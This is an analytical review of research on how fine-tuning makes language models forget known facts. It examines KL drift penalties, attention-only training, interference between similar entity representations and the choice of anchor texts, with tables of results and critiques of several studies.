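### Keeping old facts by not learning new ones

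A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately. Earlier research had linked the feed-forward layers to the storage of facts. Kaplan and colleagues therefore trained some parts of the network and froze the rest, with no drift penalty:

| Weights trained | Held-out known facts | New facts |
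|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 0.931 | 0.010 |
| Feed-forward layers, output matrix only | 0.918 | 0.086 |
| Feed-forward layers, input matrices only | 0.883 | 0.242 |
| Feed-forward layers, all matrices | 0.782 | 0.941 |
| Everything (ordinary SFT) | 0.780 | 0.946 |

Attention-only training kept more old facts than the drift penalty did, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. It still learned the format and got 94.6% of the known training facts right. Attention-only training is therefore no use for adding new knowledge, but it takes little compute and works well for teaching a model a style of answering from data that happen to contain unfamiliar facts.

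Kaplan and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends on how much the model learns, regardless of which weights it uses. They describe the relation as monotonic, which is nearly right. But when they trained only the attention matrices that compute the values passed between tokens, the model learned 0.5% of the new facts and scored 0.901 on the old ones, lower than a model that learned 8.6% and scored 0.918.

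It is also unclear whether attention-only training works as well in larger models. In discussing those models, Kaplan and colleagues write that training the whole attention block does not protect old facts and that one has to train a single type of matrix within it. Their figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter model show the opposite, and they give no figures for the larger models.

### Reference model, penalty weight and temperature

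The choice of reference model mattered a great deal. Kaplan and colleagues compared snapshots from different points in training, including the original model before any fine-tuning. With the original model as the reference, the trained model learned new facts most slowly and ended with the lowest accuracy on held-out known facts.

The untouched model has lost no facts, but it has not learned the answer format either. Using it as the reference therefore makes the penalty work against that format on every training question, including those about known facts. Suppose that after the bare question "Where is Paris located?" the untouched model gives "France" a probability of only 0.2 and "The", the start of a full sentence, 0.6. At λ = 1 and a temperature of 1, the optimum for "France" is then (1 + 0.2)/2, or 0.6, with "The" still at 0.3. If the reference is instead a snapshot that already gives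 "France" 0.95, the optimum is 0.975. Held-out questions have no task loss of their own, so the model can answer them in the right format only if the format carries over from training. Kaplan and colleagues therefore caution that the low held-out score may reflect poor learning of the task rather than lost facts.

A snapshot taken after one epoch gave the best retention, and each later snapshot did worse. Kaplan and colleagues attribute this to the later snapshots having already begun to drift. Such drift would be odd if the snapshots came from training on known facts alone, which left held-out accuracy stable for the whole run. It would make more sense if the later snapshots had also been trained on new facts, but the description of the sweep doesn't make clear whether they were.

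They compared penalty weights from 0.1 to 1.5. At 0.1 and 0.5, the model learned the new facts quickly but lost more of the old ones. At 1.5, it kept far more of the old facts but needed many more epochs to learn the new ones. They chose 1 as a compromise.

Temperatures of 2 and 4 made learning smoother from epoch to epoch, but held-out accuracy was noticeably lower than at 0.5 and 1. Final accuracy on the new facts was about the same at the low temperatures.

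These sweeps are weaker evidence about the default settings than they seem. Kaplan and colleagues varied both the snapshot and λ at τ = 2, using a second-epoch snapshot for the λ sweep, whereas the default uses τ = 0.5 and a first-epoch snapshot. The cap of λτ on the penalty's gradient is therefore 2 at the middle of the λ sweep and 0.5 at the default. The limit on the favourite's lead also changes. At τ = 2 it is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.33 for λ = 1.5, so a strong penalty could stop the model from learning some answers. The best result in the sweeps came from a second-epoch snapshot with λ and τ both at 1. Anyone using the method on another model would do well to tune λ and τ together.

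Kaplan and colleagues also judged the settings by accuracy on held-out known facts and mention no separate tuning set, which may slightly inflate the final score. The advantage over SFT is too large for this to explain much of it.

### A test on ordinary instruction data

Real fine-tuning data seldom look like a list of capitals, so Kaplan and colleagues also ran a more realistic test. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for five epochs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with model-written answers. They left the penalty's settings unchanged.

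To measure forgetting, they had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, pick out the Alpaca examples that contain facts and turn those facts into short questions. They set 1,000 aside for testing and scored the 229 that were HighlyKnown. The same model judged the quality of answers to 200 instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard benchmark, by comparing each with a reference answer.

| Training | Factual accuracy at the end | Answers preferred by the judge (epoch 4) |
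|---|---|---|
| None | 0.820 | 38.8% |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.795 | 50.5% |
| Drift penalty | 0.852 | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 0.860 | 47.2% |

The ordering matches the controlled test, but the evidence is much weaker. The penalty's advantage over SFT in factual accuracy is 5.7 points, or 13 questions. Its advantage in answer quality is under two points, while the judge's scores for the same untrained model varied by two points, from 37.8% to 39.8%. The penalty did no visible harm to answer quality, but the difference is too small to show that it helped.

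The result also depends on when training stops. SFT reached 0.869 after the third epoch, higher than training with the penalty reached at any point, then fell to 0.803 after the fourth. Someone who stopped SFT at epoch 3 would have had no reason to use the penalty for keeping facts. Kaplan and colleagues chose epoch 4 for the quality comparison because the judge's preference peaked there, so keeping facts and improving answers conflicted somewhat. But with only 229 questions, the peak at epoch 3 could be partly luck.

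Kaplan and colleagues do not report how many new facts each model learned in the Alpaca test. This matters because attention-only training kept the most old facts, but in the controlled test it did so by learning almost nothing new. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the examples behind the 229 questions were kept out of training. If the examples were used in training, the early rise in accuracy may partly come from the model learning the answers.

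### Facts the model only half knew

The main results concern HighlyKnown facts. Kaplan and colleagues also tested held-out facts that the model knew less well. These are approximate accuracies for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Group | Trained on known facts only | Ordinary SFT | Drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| MaybeKnown | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| WeaklyKnown | 0.04–0.05 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

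MaybeKnown facts, which made up almost a third of the development questions, gained most from the penalty, about 15 points over SFT. The larger models lost 18 to 19 points on these facts under SFT, and the penalty prevented about 90% of that loss. A likely reason is that the model gives the correct answer only slightly more probability than the alternatives, so a small change can make a wrong answer the most probable. A test confined to HighlyKnown facts therefore understates both the damage from SFT and the benefit of the penalty.

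The penalty did not improve accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts. The model answered only 15% to 17% of these correctly to begin with, and a penalty that preserves the reference model's predictions also preserves its wrong answers. More surprisingly, training only on HighlyKnown facts reduced accuracy on this group to a third or less of its starting value. Gekhman and colleagues had seen something similar in PaLM 2-S, which answered 8.5% of WeaklyKnown questions correctly after long training on HighlyKnown facts and 12.2% after long training on Unknown ones. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that training a model on facts it knows well makes it worse at retrieving those it knows weakly.

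### Other kinds of question and other skills

The held-out questions share their wording and their four relations with the training data, so they are close to the text on which the penalty compares the two models. The penalty could protect answers to these questions without protecting answers to others. Gekhman and colleagues tested seven relations that were absent from training. In their regression, the coefficient for fitting Unknown facts was −3.0 on those relations, against −8.3 on the trained ones. There may therefore be less forgetting to prevent on unrelated questions, but Kaplan and colleagues' controlled test does not show whether the penalty prevents it.

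In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how often a model that seems to have forgotten a fact is only expressing it badly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical multiple-choice questions, and its exact-match score on TriviaQA, a general quiz dataset, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. In 77.3% of 300 cases where the model had answered correctly before training but not after, the new answer was too wordy or in the wrong format. Adding four solved examples to the prompt recovered 90% of them. Format is a less plausible explanation in Kaplan and colleagues' test, where training and test questions have the same form, but Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the "forgotten" facts may still be in the weights.

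The controlled test did not measure skill in mathematics, coding or following instructions. *Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on long reasoning traces and found that a reverse KL penalty did not preserve such skills. With a weak penalty the model still forgot, and a strong one mainly suppressed learning.

A closer comparison comes from Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, who taught new facts to three instruction-tuned models of about 4 billion parameters. Each model trained on 9,600 questions and answers drawn from either technical documents or recent biomedical articles. One of their baselines added a forward KL penalty on those answers, with λ at 0.25 and the untouched instruction-tuned model as the reference. Averaged over the six combinations of model and subject, scores changed by the following number of percentage points:

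| Test | Ordinary SFT | Drift penalty |
|---|---|---|
| New facts, asked in new wording | +15.2 | +14.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | −28.0 | −12.7 |
| Code (HumanEval+) | −30.5 | −21.4 |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | −36.0 | −23.7 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | −44.9 | −43.3 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | −0.4 | +0.1 |

The penalty reduced learning only slightly and prevented over half of the decline in mathematics, but it left large declines in code and reasoning and did almost nothing for instruction following. Kaplan and colleagues' settings might have worked better, since Shi and colleagues used a smaller λ and chose it for a different method. But a stronger penalty on the same text may not be enough. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and after SFT the models' typical reply to an instruction-following prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. With the penalty,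 replies were still only about a fifth of their original length. The penalty compared the two models' outputs only on short factual answers, so the training loss did not directly penalise equally short answers to other prompts.

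## Why holding outputs steady protects facts outside the training data

In the controlled test, the penalty compares the two models only on training questions, yet it preserves answers to questions that never appear in training. Explaining this requires knowing why ordinary fine-tuning changes those answers. Kaplan and colleagues consider three possible reasons.

One possible cause of forgetting is limited capacity. A model can store only so much, so new facts can push out old ones. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that modern language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. They trained a 6-million-parameter model on so much text that it was nearly full, after which it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. If capacity were the cause here, forgetting should grow with the number of new facts, whatever those facts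 are about.

Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model to guess, because it rewards the model for answering every question, including those it has no knowledge about. Gekhman and colleagues described this as a common conjecture. In its simplest form, the conjecture implies that any set of unknown facts should do about the same harm.

The last explanation for forgetting is interference between similar entities. These entities have similar hidden representations, so a weight change that alters the model's answer about one also alters its answers about the others. Forgetting should therefore be worst for facts about entities that resemble the new ones.

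### Invented places

To tell these apart, Kaplan and colleagues taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B which countries some invented places are in. They made realistic names for some of the places by splitting real place names into tokens and recombining them, so that Bergamo and Pasadena gave Bergadena, and discarded any result that matched a real place. They gave the other places random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They assigned every place a real country at random and always worded the question the same way, so the two sets differed only in the names.

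The model learned all the new facts in every run. Training on a million name-like places lowered accuracy on held-out known facts by 39 percentage points from its peak. Training on random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million.

Capacity can't explain this difference, because both sets contain the same number of facts. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that a million such facts use little of the model's capacity. Picking one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so the answers need about 8 million bits. Memorising the eight characters of each identifier, at 4 bits per character, would bring the total to 40 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold 3 billion bits.

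The guessing explanation is harder to rule out. All the identifiers begin with "Loc_", so the model could learn to guess when it sees that prefix and treat real names as before. Kaplan and colleagues also tested names between the two extremes, replacing one or two tokens of each name-like place with pieces of identifiers. They trained on 10,000 facts of each type:

| Type of name | Cosine similarity to real cities | Probability of being a city, according to a linear classifier | Points lost on held-out known facts |
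|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Both measures of similarity come from the model before any fine-tuning, so the training did not create the overlap. Forgetting rises steadily with similarity, as we would expect if interference were the cause. However, a habit of guessing could also spread more readily to real names from names that look like them, so the experiment rules out only a guessing habit that does not depend on the name.

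The kind of answer made little difference. Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries with invented country names or random labels and again trained on a million facts. With either kind of answer, the loss was 38 to 41 points for name-like places and 4 points for identifiers.

It is less clear whether the interference comes from similar meaning or similar spelling. Bergadena looks like a city name and shares tokens with two real ones, so replacing its tokens reduces both kinds of similarity. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested the two separately by varying the wording and meaning of questions. They trained the same Qwen model on reasoning questions about invented people, some of whom it knew nothing about. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on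 questions with the same meaning but different wording. Shared tokens may therefore account for much of the effect of the place names too.

Other experiments also found that new answers spread mainly to related questions. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, models learned from an invented passage that vermilion is the colour of joy. They then gave vermilion as the colour of sand and polluted water too, but their answers about jobs or countries changed much less. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), randomly jumbled facts spread to other prompts much less than coherent false ones, similar to how random identifiers did less harm than name-like places.

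### Movement inside the model

Interference should also be visible in the hidden representations. Kaplan and colleagues took each held-out entity's vector at the last token of its name, in the 14th of the model's 28 layers, and measured its cosine distance from the original model's vector. This distance rose to about 5% in the first epoch of every run, while the model was learning the question format. With ordinary SFT on 10,000 name-like places, it kept rising to 11%. It stayed near 5% with the drift penalty, and also when the model learned identifiers without a penalty.

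This is one of six drift measures they report. The last three in the table use pairs of one new and one held-out question that have the same correct answer:

| What it measures | Ordinary SFT | Drift penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Distance held-out entities moved | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Average change in similarity between held-out entities | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Change in similarity between held-out and new entities | −0.09 | about 0 |
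| Share of likeliest answer tokens the two questions have in common (45% before training) | 17% | 36% |
| Correlation between the trained model's ranking of answers to the new question and the original model's for the held-out one | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| The same comparison using probabilities (Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL) | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The first two are the most useful because they show that ordinary SFT rearranges the held-out entities relative to one another, and that the penalty prevents most of this rearrangement.

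Kaplan and colleagues take all six as evidence of interference, but the output measures are ambiguous. They interpret the higher rank correlation as the new and old entities growing more alike, but the loss of shared answer tokens as the two groups separating. The correlation could rise simply because the model has learned the new facts. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model should rank countries for Bergadena more like the original model ranked them for Athens.

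### How a new fact leaks into an old one

Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of similarity by treating the model as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors and retrieves one when given the other. Earlier work gives this idea some support. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) treated a feed-forward layer as such a memory and developed a way to insert facts directly into it. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) found that, in a toy transformer, prompts with the same answer had similar stored vectors, while the vectors for a different fact were clearly distinct.

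Each subject x has a key kₓ, the vector that represents it inside the model, and each answer y has an output vector u_y. The memory is a single matrix, the sum over all stored facts of the answer's output vector times the subject's key:

W = Σₓ u_f(x) kₓᵀ

where f(x) is the stored answer for x. The logit of any answer y is then u_yᵀ W kₓ.

Now train on a new fact with key k_new and answer a. One step against the cross-entropy gradient, with learning rate η, changes the memory by

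ΔW = η (u_a − ū) k_newᵀ

Here ū is the average of the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. This is a rank-one update, since it is the product of a single column and a single row. When the model looks up an old fact with key k_old, the logit of y has changed by

u_yᵀ ΔW k_old = η u_yᵀ(u_a − ū) · (k_newᵀ k_old)

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys, which equals their cosine similarity if both have length 1. The new subject's key overlaps fully with itself, so the new subject gets the full change, and the old subject gets a fraction of it equal to the overlap between the two keys.

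Suppose, with made-up numbers, that training raises the logit of Greece relative to Italy by 2.0 for Bergadena, and that the model preferred Italy by 1.0 for Milan before training. If their keys have an overlap of 0.7, Milan's logits shift by 1.4 towards Greece, and the model now prefers Greece for Milan. If the overlap is only 0.05, the shift is 0.1 and the answer doesn't change.

With many new facts, pushes in different directions partly cancel, so their typical sum grows with the square root of their number. Kaplan and colleagues derive a rule in which the chance of forgetting an old fact falls as this ratio rises:

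m / (η √(S/d))

Here m is the old fact's margin, d is the number of dimensions in a key, and S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and all the new ones. A hundred times as many new facts, each with the same overlap, would make the typical push ten times as large. The rule also fits the heavier losses on MaybeKnown facts, which presumably have smaller margins.

Kaplan and colleagues argue that a drift penalty works because it constrains the logits, where the interference occurs. A weight penalty depends on the size of ΔW, which is the same whether or not the new key resembles Milan's. But the drift penalty is not computed on Milan's question either, so the argument needs another step, which the paper doesn't write out. The penalty adds λ(p − q) to the gradient on each logit, so the update becomes

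ΔW = η [(u_a − ū) − λ(ū − ū_ref)] k_newᵀ

where ū_ref is the average output vector weighted by the reference model's probabilities. The penalty's correction is multiplied by the same key as the new fact, so it reaches Milan in the same proportion as the damage.

The Bergadena probabilities used earlier show roughly how large this effect is. The reference model gives Italy 0.6 and Greece 0.1, and the optimum at λ = 1 gives them 0.30 and 0.55, which raises the logit of Greece relative to Italy by 2.4. If ordinary training took Greece to 0.99 and left Italy twice as likely as Spain, the increase would be 6.8. At an overlap of 0.3, the same logit difference for Milan would shift by 0.7 with the penalty and 2.0 without it, so only ordinary training would overturn a margin of 1.0.

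The training data also contain 8,000 known facts, including some about real places. The penalty directly holds the model's predictions for those places steady, and the keys for those places probably overlap with Milan's at least as much as Bergadena's does. Kaplan and colleagues didn't apply the penalty to the known and new facts separately, so it is unclear whether held-out facts are protected more by applying it to the known facts or to the new ones.

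### Where the theory fits poorly

The derivation assumes that every new fact has a different answer and that no held-out fact shares an answer with a new one. The experiments violate both conditions, since the answers for a million places come from a couple of hundred countries. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the rule keeps the same form, with a larger constant.

They also assume a fixed cap on any one answer's total probability across all the new questions, which they consider plausible, but it isn't for a million facts. Once the model has learned to answer with a country, the countries' probabilities add up to nearly 1 on each question, or nearly a million across all of them. With 200 countries, at least one must have a total of about 5,000. The theoretical limit on interference grows with this total, so it becomes too loose to be informative.

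The derivation also holds the keys fixed during training, but Kaplan and colleagues' own drift measurements show that they move.

A more serious problem is that the rule makes the wrong prediction when the measured similarities are used. Random identifiers have an average cosine similarity of 0.45 to real cities, far above the 0.05 in the example. Squaring the averages gives a rough value for S of 200,000 for a million identifiers and 5,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting, but they cause a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. Kaplan and colleagues say that the theory explains why even a million identifiers do little harm, but the measured similarities don't support this. They present the theory as predicting orderings rather than exact amounts, and it does rank the four name types correctly when the number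 of facts is the same.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a likely explanation for the mismatch. They split each key into a part that all subjects share and a part specific to one subject. Every new fact affects every old one through the shared part. For any country, the combined effect is proportional to the number of new places in that country minus the total probability the model already gives it across the new questions. This effect disappears once the model names each country about as often as the training data do. Kaplan and colleagues spread their places evenly over the countries, so the shared effects should largely cancel. If most of the 0.45 overlap is shared, the identifiers have little specific overlap that could cause harm.

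Palit and colleagues tested this account by pretraining a small transformer on two sets of fictional biographies, each with its own range of possible answers. They then trained it on new people. When the new answers came from both ranges, the model lost old facts slowly and steadily. When they came from only one, its recall of the other set collapsed, then partly recovered as it learned the new facts, without further training on the old ones. Subtracting the average change in logits removed the collapse. In OLMo 2 1B, an open pretrained model, removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts.

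When interference comes from overlap between specific keys, an old fact whose key barely overlaps with any training key suffers little damage, but it also gets little protection from the penalty. The penalty may protect more distant facts when the damage comes through a part that the keys share, since its correction passes through that part too, although Palit and colleagues didn't test a drift penalty. Neither mechanism gives a reason to expect protection against other kinds of damage, such as the loss of instruction following that Shi and colleagues found.

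Fine-tuning can also damage facts unrelated to the training data. When Dang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on data in which one kind of fact about invented people was entirely unknown to the model, its average accuracy on real-world questions fell from 19.9% to 16.4%. They argue that learning unknown facts makes the model pay less attention to the name in a question. Adding some known facts at the end of training restored much of the lost accuracy, even for kinds of fact that the added data did not cover. This suggests that many of the errors had a common cause, and interference between similar names would not explain that.

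Attention to names can't be the whole explanation either. When Dang and colleagues added a KL penalty on changes in the attention layers' outputs, accuracy on real-world questions improved even though attention to the names in those questions fell further.

### Is the penalty only preventing overconfidence?

A simpler explanation is that the reference model's specific predictions hardly matter. Ordinary SFT pushes the probability of each new answer towards 1, while the penalty keeps it well below 1. Perhaps any other way of limiting that probability would protect old facts equally well.

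Fine-tuning tends to make models overconfident. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that instruction tuning made several open models' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025), two models became more confident in their wrong answers after fine-tuning on a multiple-choice dataset.

There is also some evidence that training does more damage when it has to change the model's outputs more. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge*, new words spread to related prompts mainly when the model had given them a probability below one in a thousand before training. *MixSD* (2026) proposes more generally that forgetting comes from training on tokens that have low probability under the reference model. Low probability can't be the only cause in the invented-places test, unless the model gave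 the random countries much lower probabilities for name-like places than for identifiers.

The size of the push and the overlap between keys are compatible explanations, because the leak is the product of the two. The model learned the identifiers' countries perfectly and forgot little, so a strong push seems to do much harm only where keys overlap. But this doesn't show that the penalty needs a reference model to reduce the push.

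Label smoothing would be the obvious method to compare with a drift penalty. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* that the two differ only in how they distribute the rest of the target probability. Label smoothing spreads it evenly over the vocabulary, while a drift penalty spreads it in the reference model's proportions. Kaplan and colleagues did not test label smoothing and compared the penalty only with methods that restrict the weights.

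Kaplan and colleagues tested which part of the reference distribution matters. One version of the penalty compared the two models only on the reference model's 76 most likely tokens at each position. These tokens made up about 0.05% of the vocabulary but held 91% to 92% of the reference model's probability. With 10,000 name-like places, this version worked as well as the full penalty, cutting forgetting from about 10 points to 3 without slowing learning. Another version used 76 random tokens at each position and left forgetting at about 10 points. They conclude that the penalty works by preserving the relative probabilities of plausible answers.

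This experiment doesn't rule out the overconfidence reading. Both versions rescale the probabilities of the chosen tokens to add up to 1 before comparing the models, so they penalise only changes in the ratios among those tokens. A random set of 76 tokens includes the new answer at about one in 2,000 positions. At the other positions, the new answer's probability can rise to nearly 1 without being penalised. The 76 most likely tokens probably include many of the countries, so that version often does limit the new answer. Some countries presumably fall outside the 76, and the penalty wouldn't stop the new answer's probability from rising for those. If old facts near such places survived too, that would be evidence against the overconfidence reading, but Kaplan and colleagues don't report results for them separately.

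The associative-memory account predicts that label smoothing would protect old facts less well than the drift penalty does. If label smoothing gives half the target probability to Greece and spreads the other half evenly over a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, Greece would be 152,000 times as likely as Italy at the optimum, compared with less than twice as likely under the drift penalty at λ = 1. For Bergadena, the logit of Greece relative to Italy would have to rise by 13.7 instead of 2.4, so the leak to Milan would be much larger, even though the probability of Greece is about 0.5 in both cases. If label smoothing protected old facts equally well, the account would be wrong about why the penalty works.

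## Which texts the two models are compared on

A drift penalty limits changes in a model's outputs on the texts where the training code computes it, and on any other texts whose predictions change along with those. Written with the texts included, the loss is

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · (average over x in A of KLₓ)

where A is the chosen set of texts and KLₓ is the KL divergence between the two models on text x, averaged over its tokens. Van de Ven and colleagues call the members of A anchor points. In Kaplan and colleagues' controlled test, the anchor points were the training questions themselves, which closely resembled the held-out ones. Shi and colleagues also used the new training answers, and their models still lost most of their ability to follow instructions.

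Van de Ven and colleagues warn that inputs from a new task are not guaranteed to be suitable anchor points for old tasks. They tend to work when the old and new inputs have a similar structure, for example when every task uses natural images. Robins showed in 1995 that even random patterns can work reasonably well on simple problems, but harder problems need anchor points that represent what the network did before. Storing all the old inputs would provide these, but would take a lot of storage and computation. How best to choose a smaller set is still largely an open question.

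### The new training text

Using the new training text as anchor points requires no extra data. Riemer and colleagues tested this on four Qwen 2.5 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model with LoRA on 1,000 examples of one of five tasks: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing questions, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing headlines. They computed the penalty, reverse KL, on the task text. In some runs they also mixed in one or more passages of ordinary web text per training example and trained on those passages with the usual next-token loss.

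They measured learning as the rise in a score for how closely the model's answers matched the reference answers, which began at about 81. Forgetting was the fall in the average score on six general benchmarks, which cover common sense, coding, instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness. The table gives points forgotten, then points learned, averaged over the four models:

| Penalty weight | No web text | One passage per example | Three passages per example |
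|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 / 2.5 | 5.4 / 2.4 | 4.6 / 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 / 2.7 | 2.8 / 2.6 | 2.0 / 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 / 1.8 | −0.1 / 1.5 | −0.1 / 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.7 | −0.2 / 0.4 | −0.1 / 0.4 |

(The paper prints 2.7 for learning with three passages and no penalty, but the four models' scores average about 2.5.)

Without web text, a penalty weight of 0.01 prevented 92% of the forgetting and kept 72% of the learning. A weight of 0.1 prevented all of the forgetting, but mostly by stopping the models from learning. A weight of 0.001 nearly halved forgetting, and the models learned slightly more than they did without the penalty. Combining that weight with three passages of web text gave the best result of the settings that didn't reduce learning.

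These weights are much smaller than the λ = 1 that Kaplan and colleagues used, yet 0.1 blocked most of the learning. In the single-token arithmetic above, reverse KL at λ = 0.1 let the probability of a new answer rise from 0.001 to 0.97. The penalty here seems to have been stronger than its weight suggests, perhaps because the code sums KL over the tokens of a text but averages the task loss.

The result is much better than the one Shi and colleagues got with the same kind of anchor points. This may be partly because their penalty had a weaker effect, reducing learning by only 8%, compared with 28% for the weight of 0.01 here. The new text may therefore protect general skills better than their experiment suggests, but with a larger reduction in learning.

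Larger models forgot more. Without a penalty or web text, scores fell by 9.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 14.4 at 3 billion, 17.1 at 7 billion and 20.9 at 14 billion. The largest model finished at 47.4, slightly below the smallest model's score before training. The larger models started with higher scores, but they also lost a greater share of them. However, Riemer and colleagues chose the learning rate in trials on the 3-billion-parameter model and used it for all four. If that rate was too high for the larger models, that would explain some of the pattern.

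None of the five tasks teaches new facts, and most of the six benchmarks test skills. The grid is therefore good evidence about whether a model keeps its skills while learning a new way of answering, but weak evidence about whether it keeps old facts while learning new ones.

A study with more factual training data measured only what the model gained. In *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models on about 15,000 questions and worked answers made from electronics textbooks, along with 20,000 general reasoning examples. Over three runs of a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on an analog-circuit test averaged 81.5% with ordinary SFT and 83.9% with a reverse KL penalty at λ = 0.1. The gap was far larger with a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.6% with ordinary SFT and 79.9% with the penalty.

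Chen and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the language and reasoning abilities that the test also requires. That is plausible, particularly for the smaller model, but they did not measure those abilities separately. The penalty did not help QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Training on the domain lowered its accuracy on the circuit test from 80.8% to 74.3% with ordinary SFT and to 74.5% with the penalty.

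### Selected positions in the new text

The penalty need not cover every token of a text. In *Entropy-KL Selective Fine-Tuning*, or EKSFT, the training code picks out two groups of tokens in each batch. One group has the highest entropy, meaning that the model is least certain what comes next. The other has the highest KL divergence from the reference model. The method, from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, removes both groups from the task loss and applies the penalty only to them:

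L = CE(tokens outside M) − λ_H · H(tokens in M) + λ_KL · KL(tokens in M)

M is the union of the two groups, CE is the average cross-entropy, H is the average entropy, and KL is the average reverse KL divergence. The entropy term rewards the model for staying uncertain at those positions.

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 3,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems, then tested them on four sets of competition problems. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 41.7% accuracy with EKSFT and 41.0% with ordinary SFT. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% with EKSFT and 39.1% with ordinary SFT. Removing the KL term lowered the larger model's score on AIME 2024, one of the four sets, from 47.2% to 42.2%. These scores measure the skill being trained and do not measure what the models forgot.

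EKSFT is a poor fit for knowledge injection. It rests on the idea that SFT should bring out abilities the model already has rather than make it memorise content, and a new fact is the kind of content it leaves out. If the model is trained on the statement that Bergadena is in Greece, its uncertainty is likely to be high at the token "Greece", so EKSFT would probably remove that token from the task loss and penalise any change in the prediction there. Someone teaching facts would want roughly the opposite, where the task loss applies to the new answer and the penalty applies to everything around it.

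### Ordinary text from the web or an encyclopedia

General text covers far more of what a model can do than a set of new answers does. Replay trains the model on this text to predict the next word, while a drift penalty trains it to keep the reference model's probabilities for the next word, regardless of which word follows in the text.

Riemer and colleagues used OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, as a substitute for the models' original training data. Adding one passage per training example cut forgetting by about two thirds, even without a penalty. Adding more helped little further, as forgetting was 4.6 points with three passages and 4.9 with seven.

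Replaying substitute text can also make forgetting worse. Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They measured forgetting as the fall in accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. For general text, they used the training data of OLMo 3, a different model whose makers do publish their data. Replaying this text caused more forgetting than training on Verilog alone, but a forward KL penalty on the same text almost eliminated forgetting.

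Their explanation is that replay forces the model to learn a second new distribution, that of OLMo's data, while the KL penalty only discourages changes to its predictions. It is less clear why the same kind of replay helped Riemer and colleagues. Their models had many more abilities to lose, including coding and instruction following, so replay could do some damage and still reduce forgetting overall. OpenWebText may also resemble Qwen's training data more closely than OLMo's data resemble Llama's.

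In *Writability and the Pathway*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that anchor points unrelated to the new facts can reduce drift without preventing the model from memorising those facts. They attached memory modules to a frozen copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each module uses the last two or three tokens to look up rows in a table, then adds the result to the model's hidden representation. The team taught the modules 50 made-up facts, such as the year a fictional place was founded. They penalised the squared change in the modules' outputs on 63 short windows of Wikipedia text, so the penalty acted inside the network instead of on the token probabilities.

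The penalty roughly halved the KL divergence on other Wikipedia text, from 0.0017 to 0.0008 per token when training changed only table rows and from 0.0095 to 0.0039 when it also changed the weights that read them. In every run the model completed all 50 training sentences correctly. It did worse on questions in a new form. In the runs that also changed the reading weights, 28.7% of replies contained the right answer without the penalty and 22.0% with it.

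Some of the lost replies may not have reflected knowledge of the facts. The modules also gave answers from the training set to questions about places that were not in that set. They did this on 31.3% of such questions without the penalty and 22.0% with it. Gao and colleagues did not test facts that GPT-2 already knew, so the experiment shows less drift on general text but does not show whether the model retained knowledge better.

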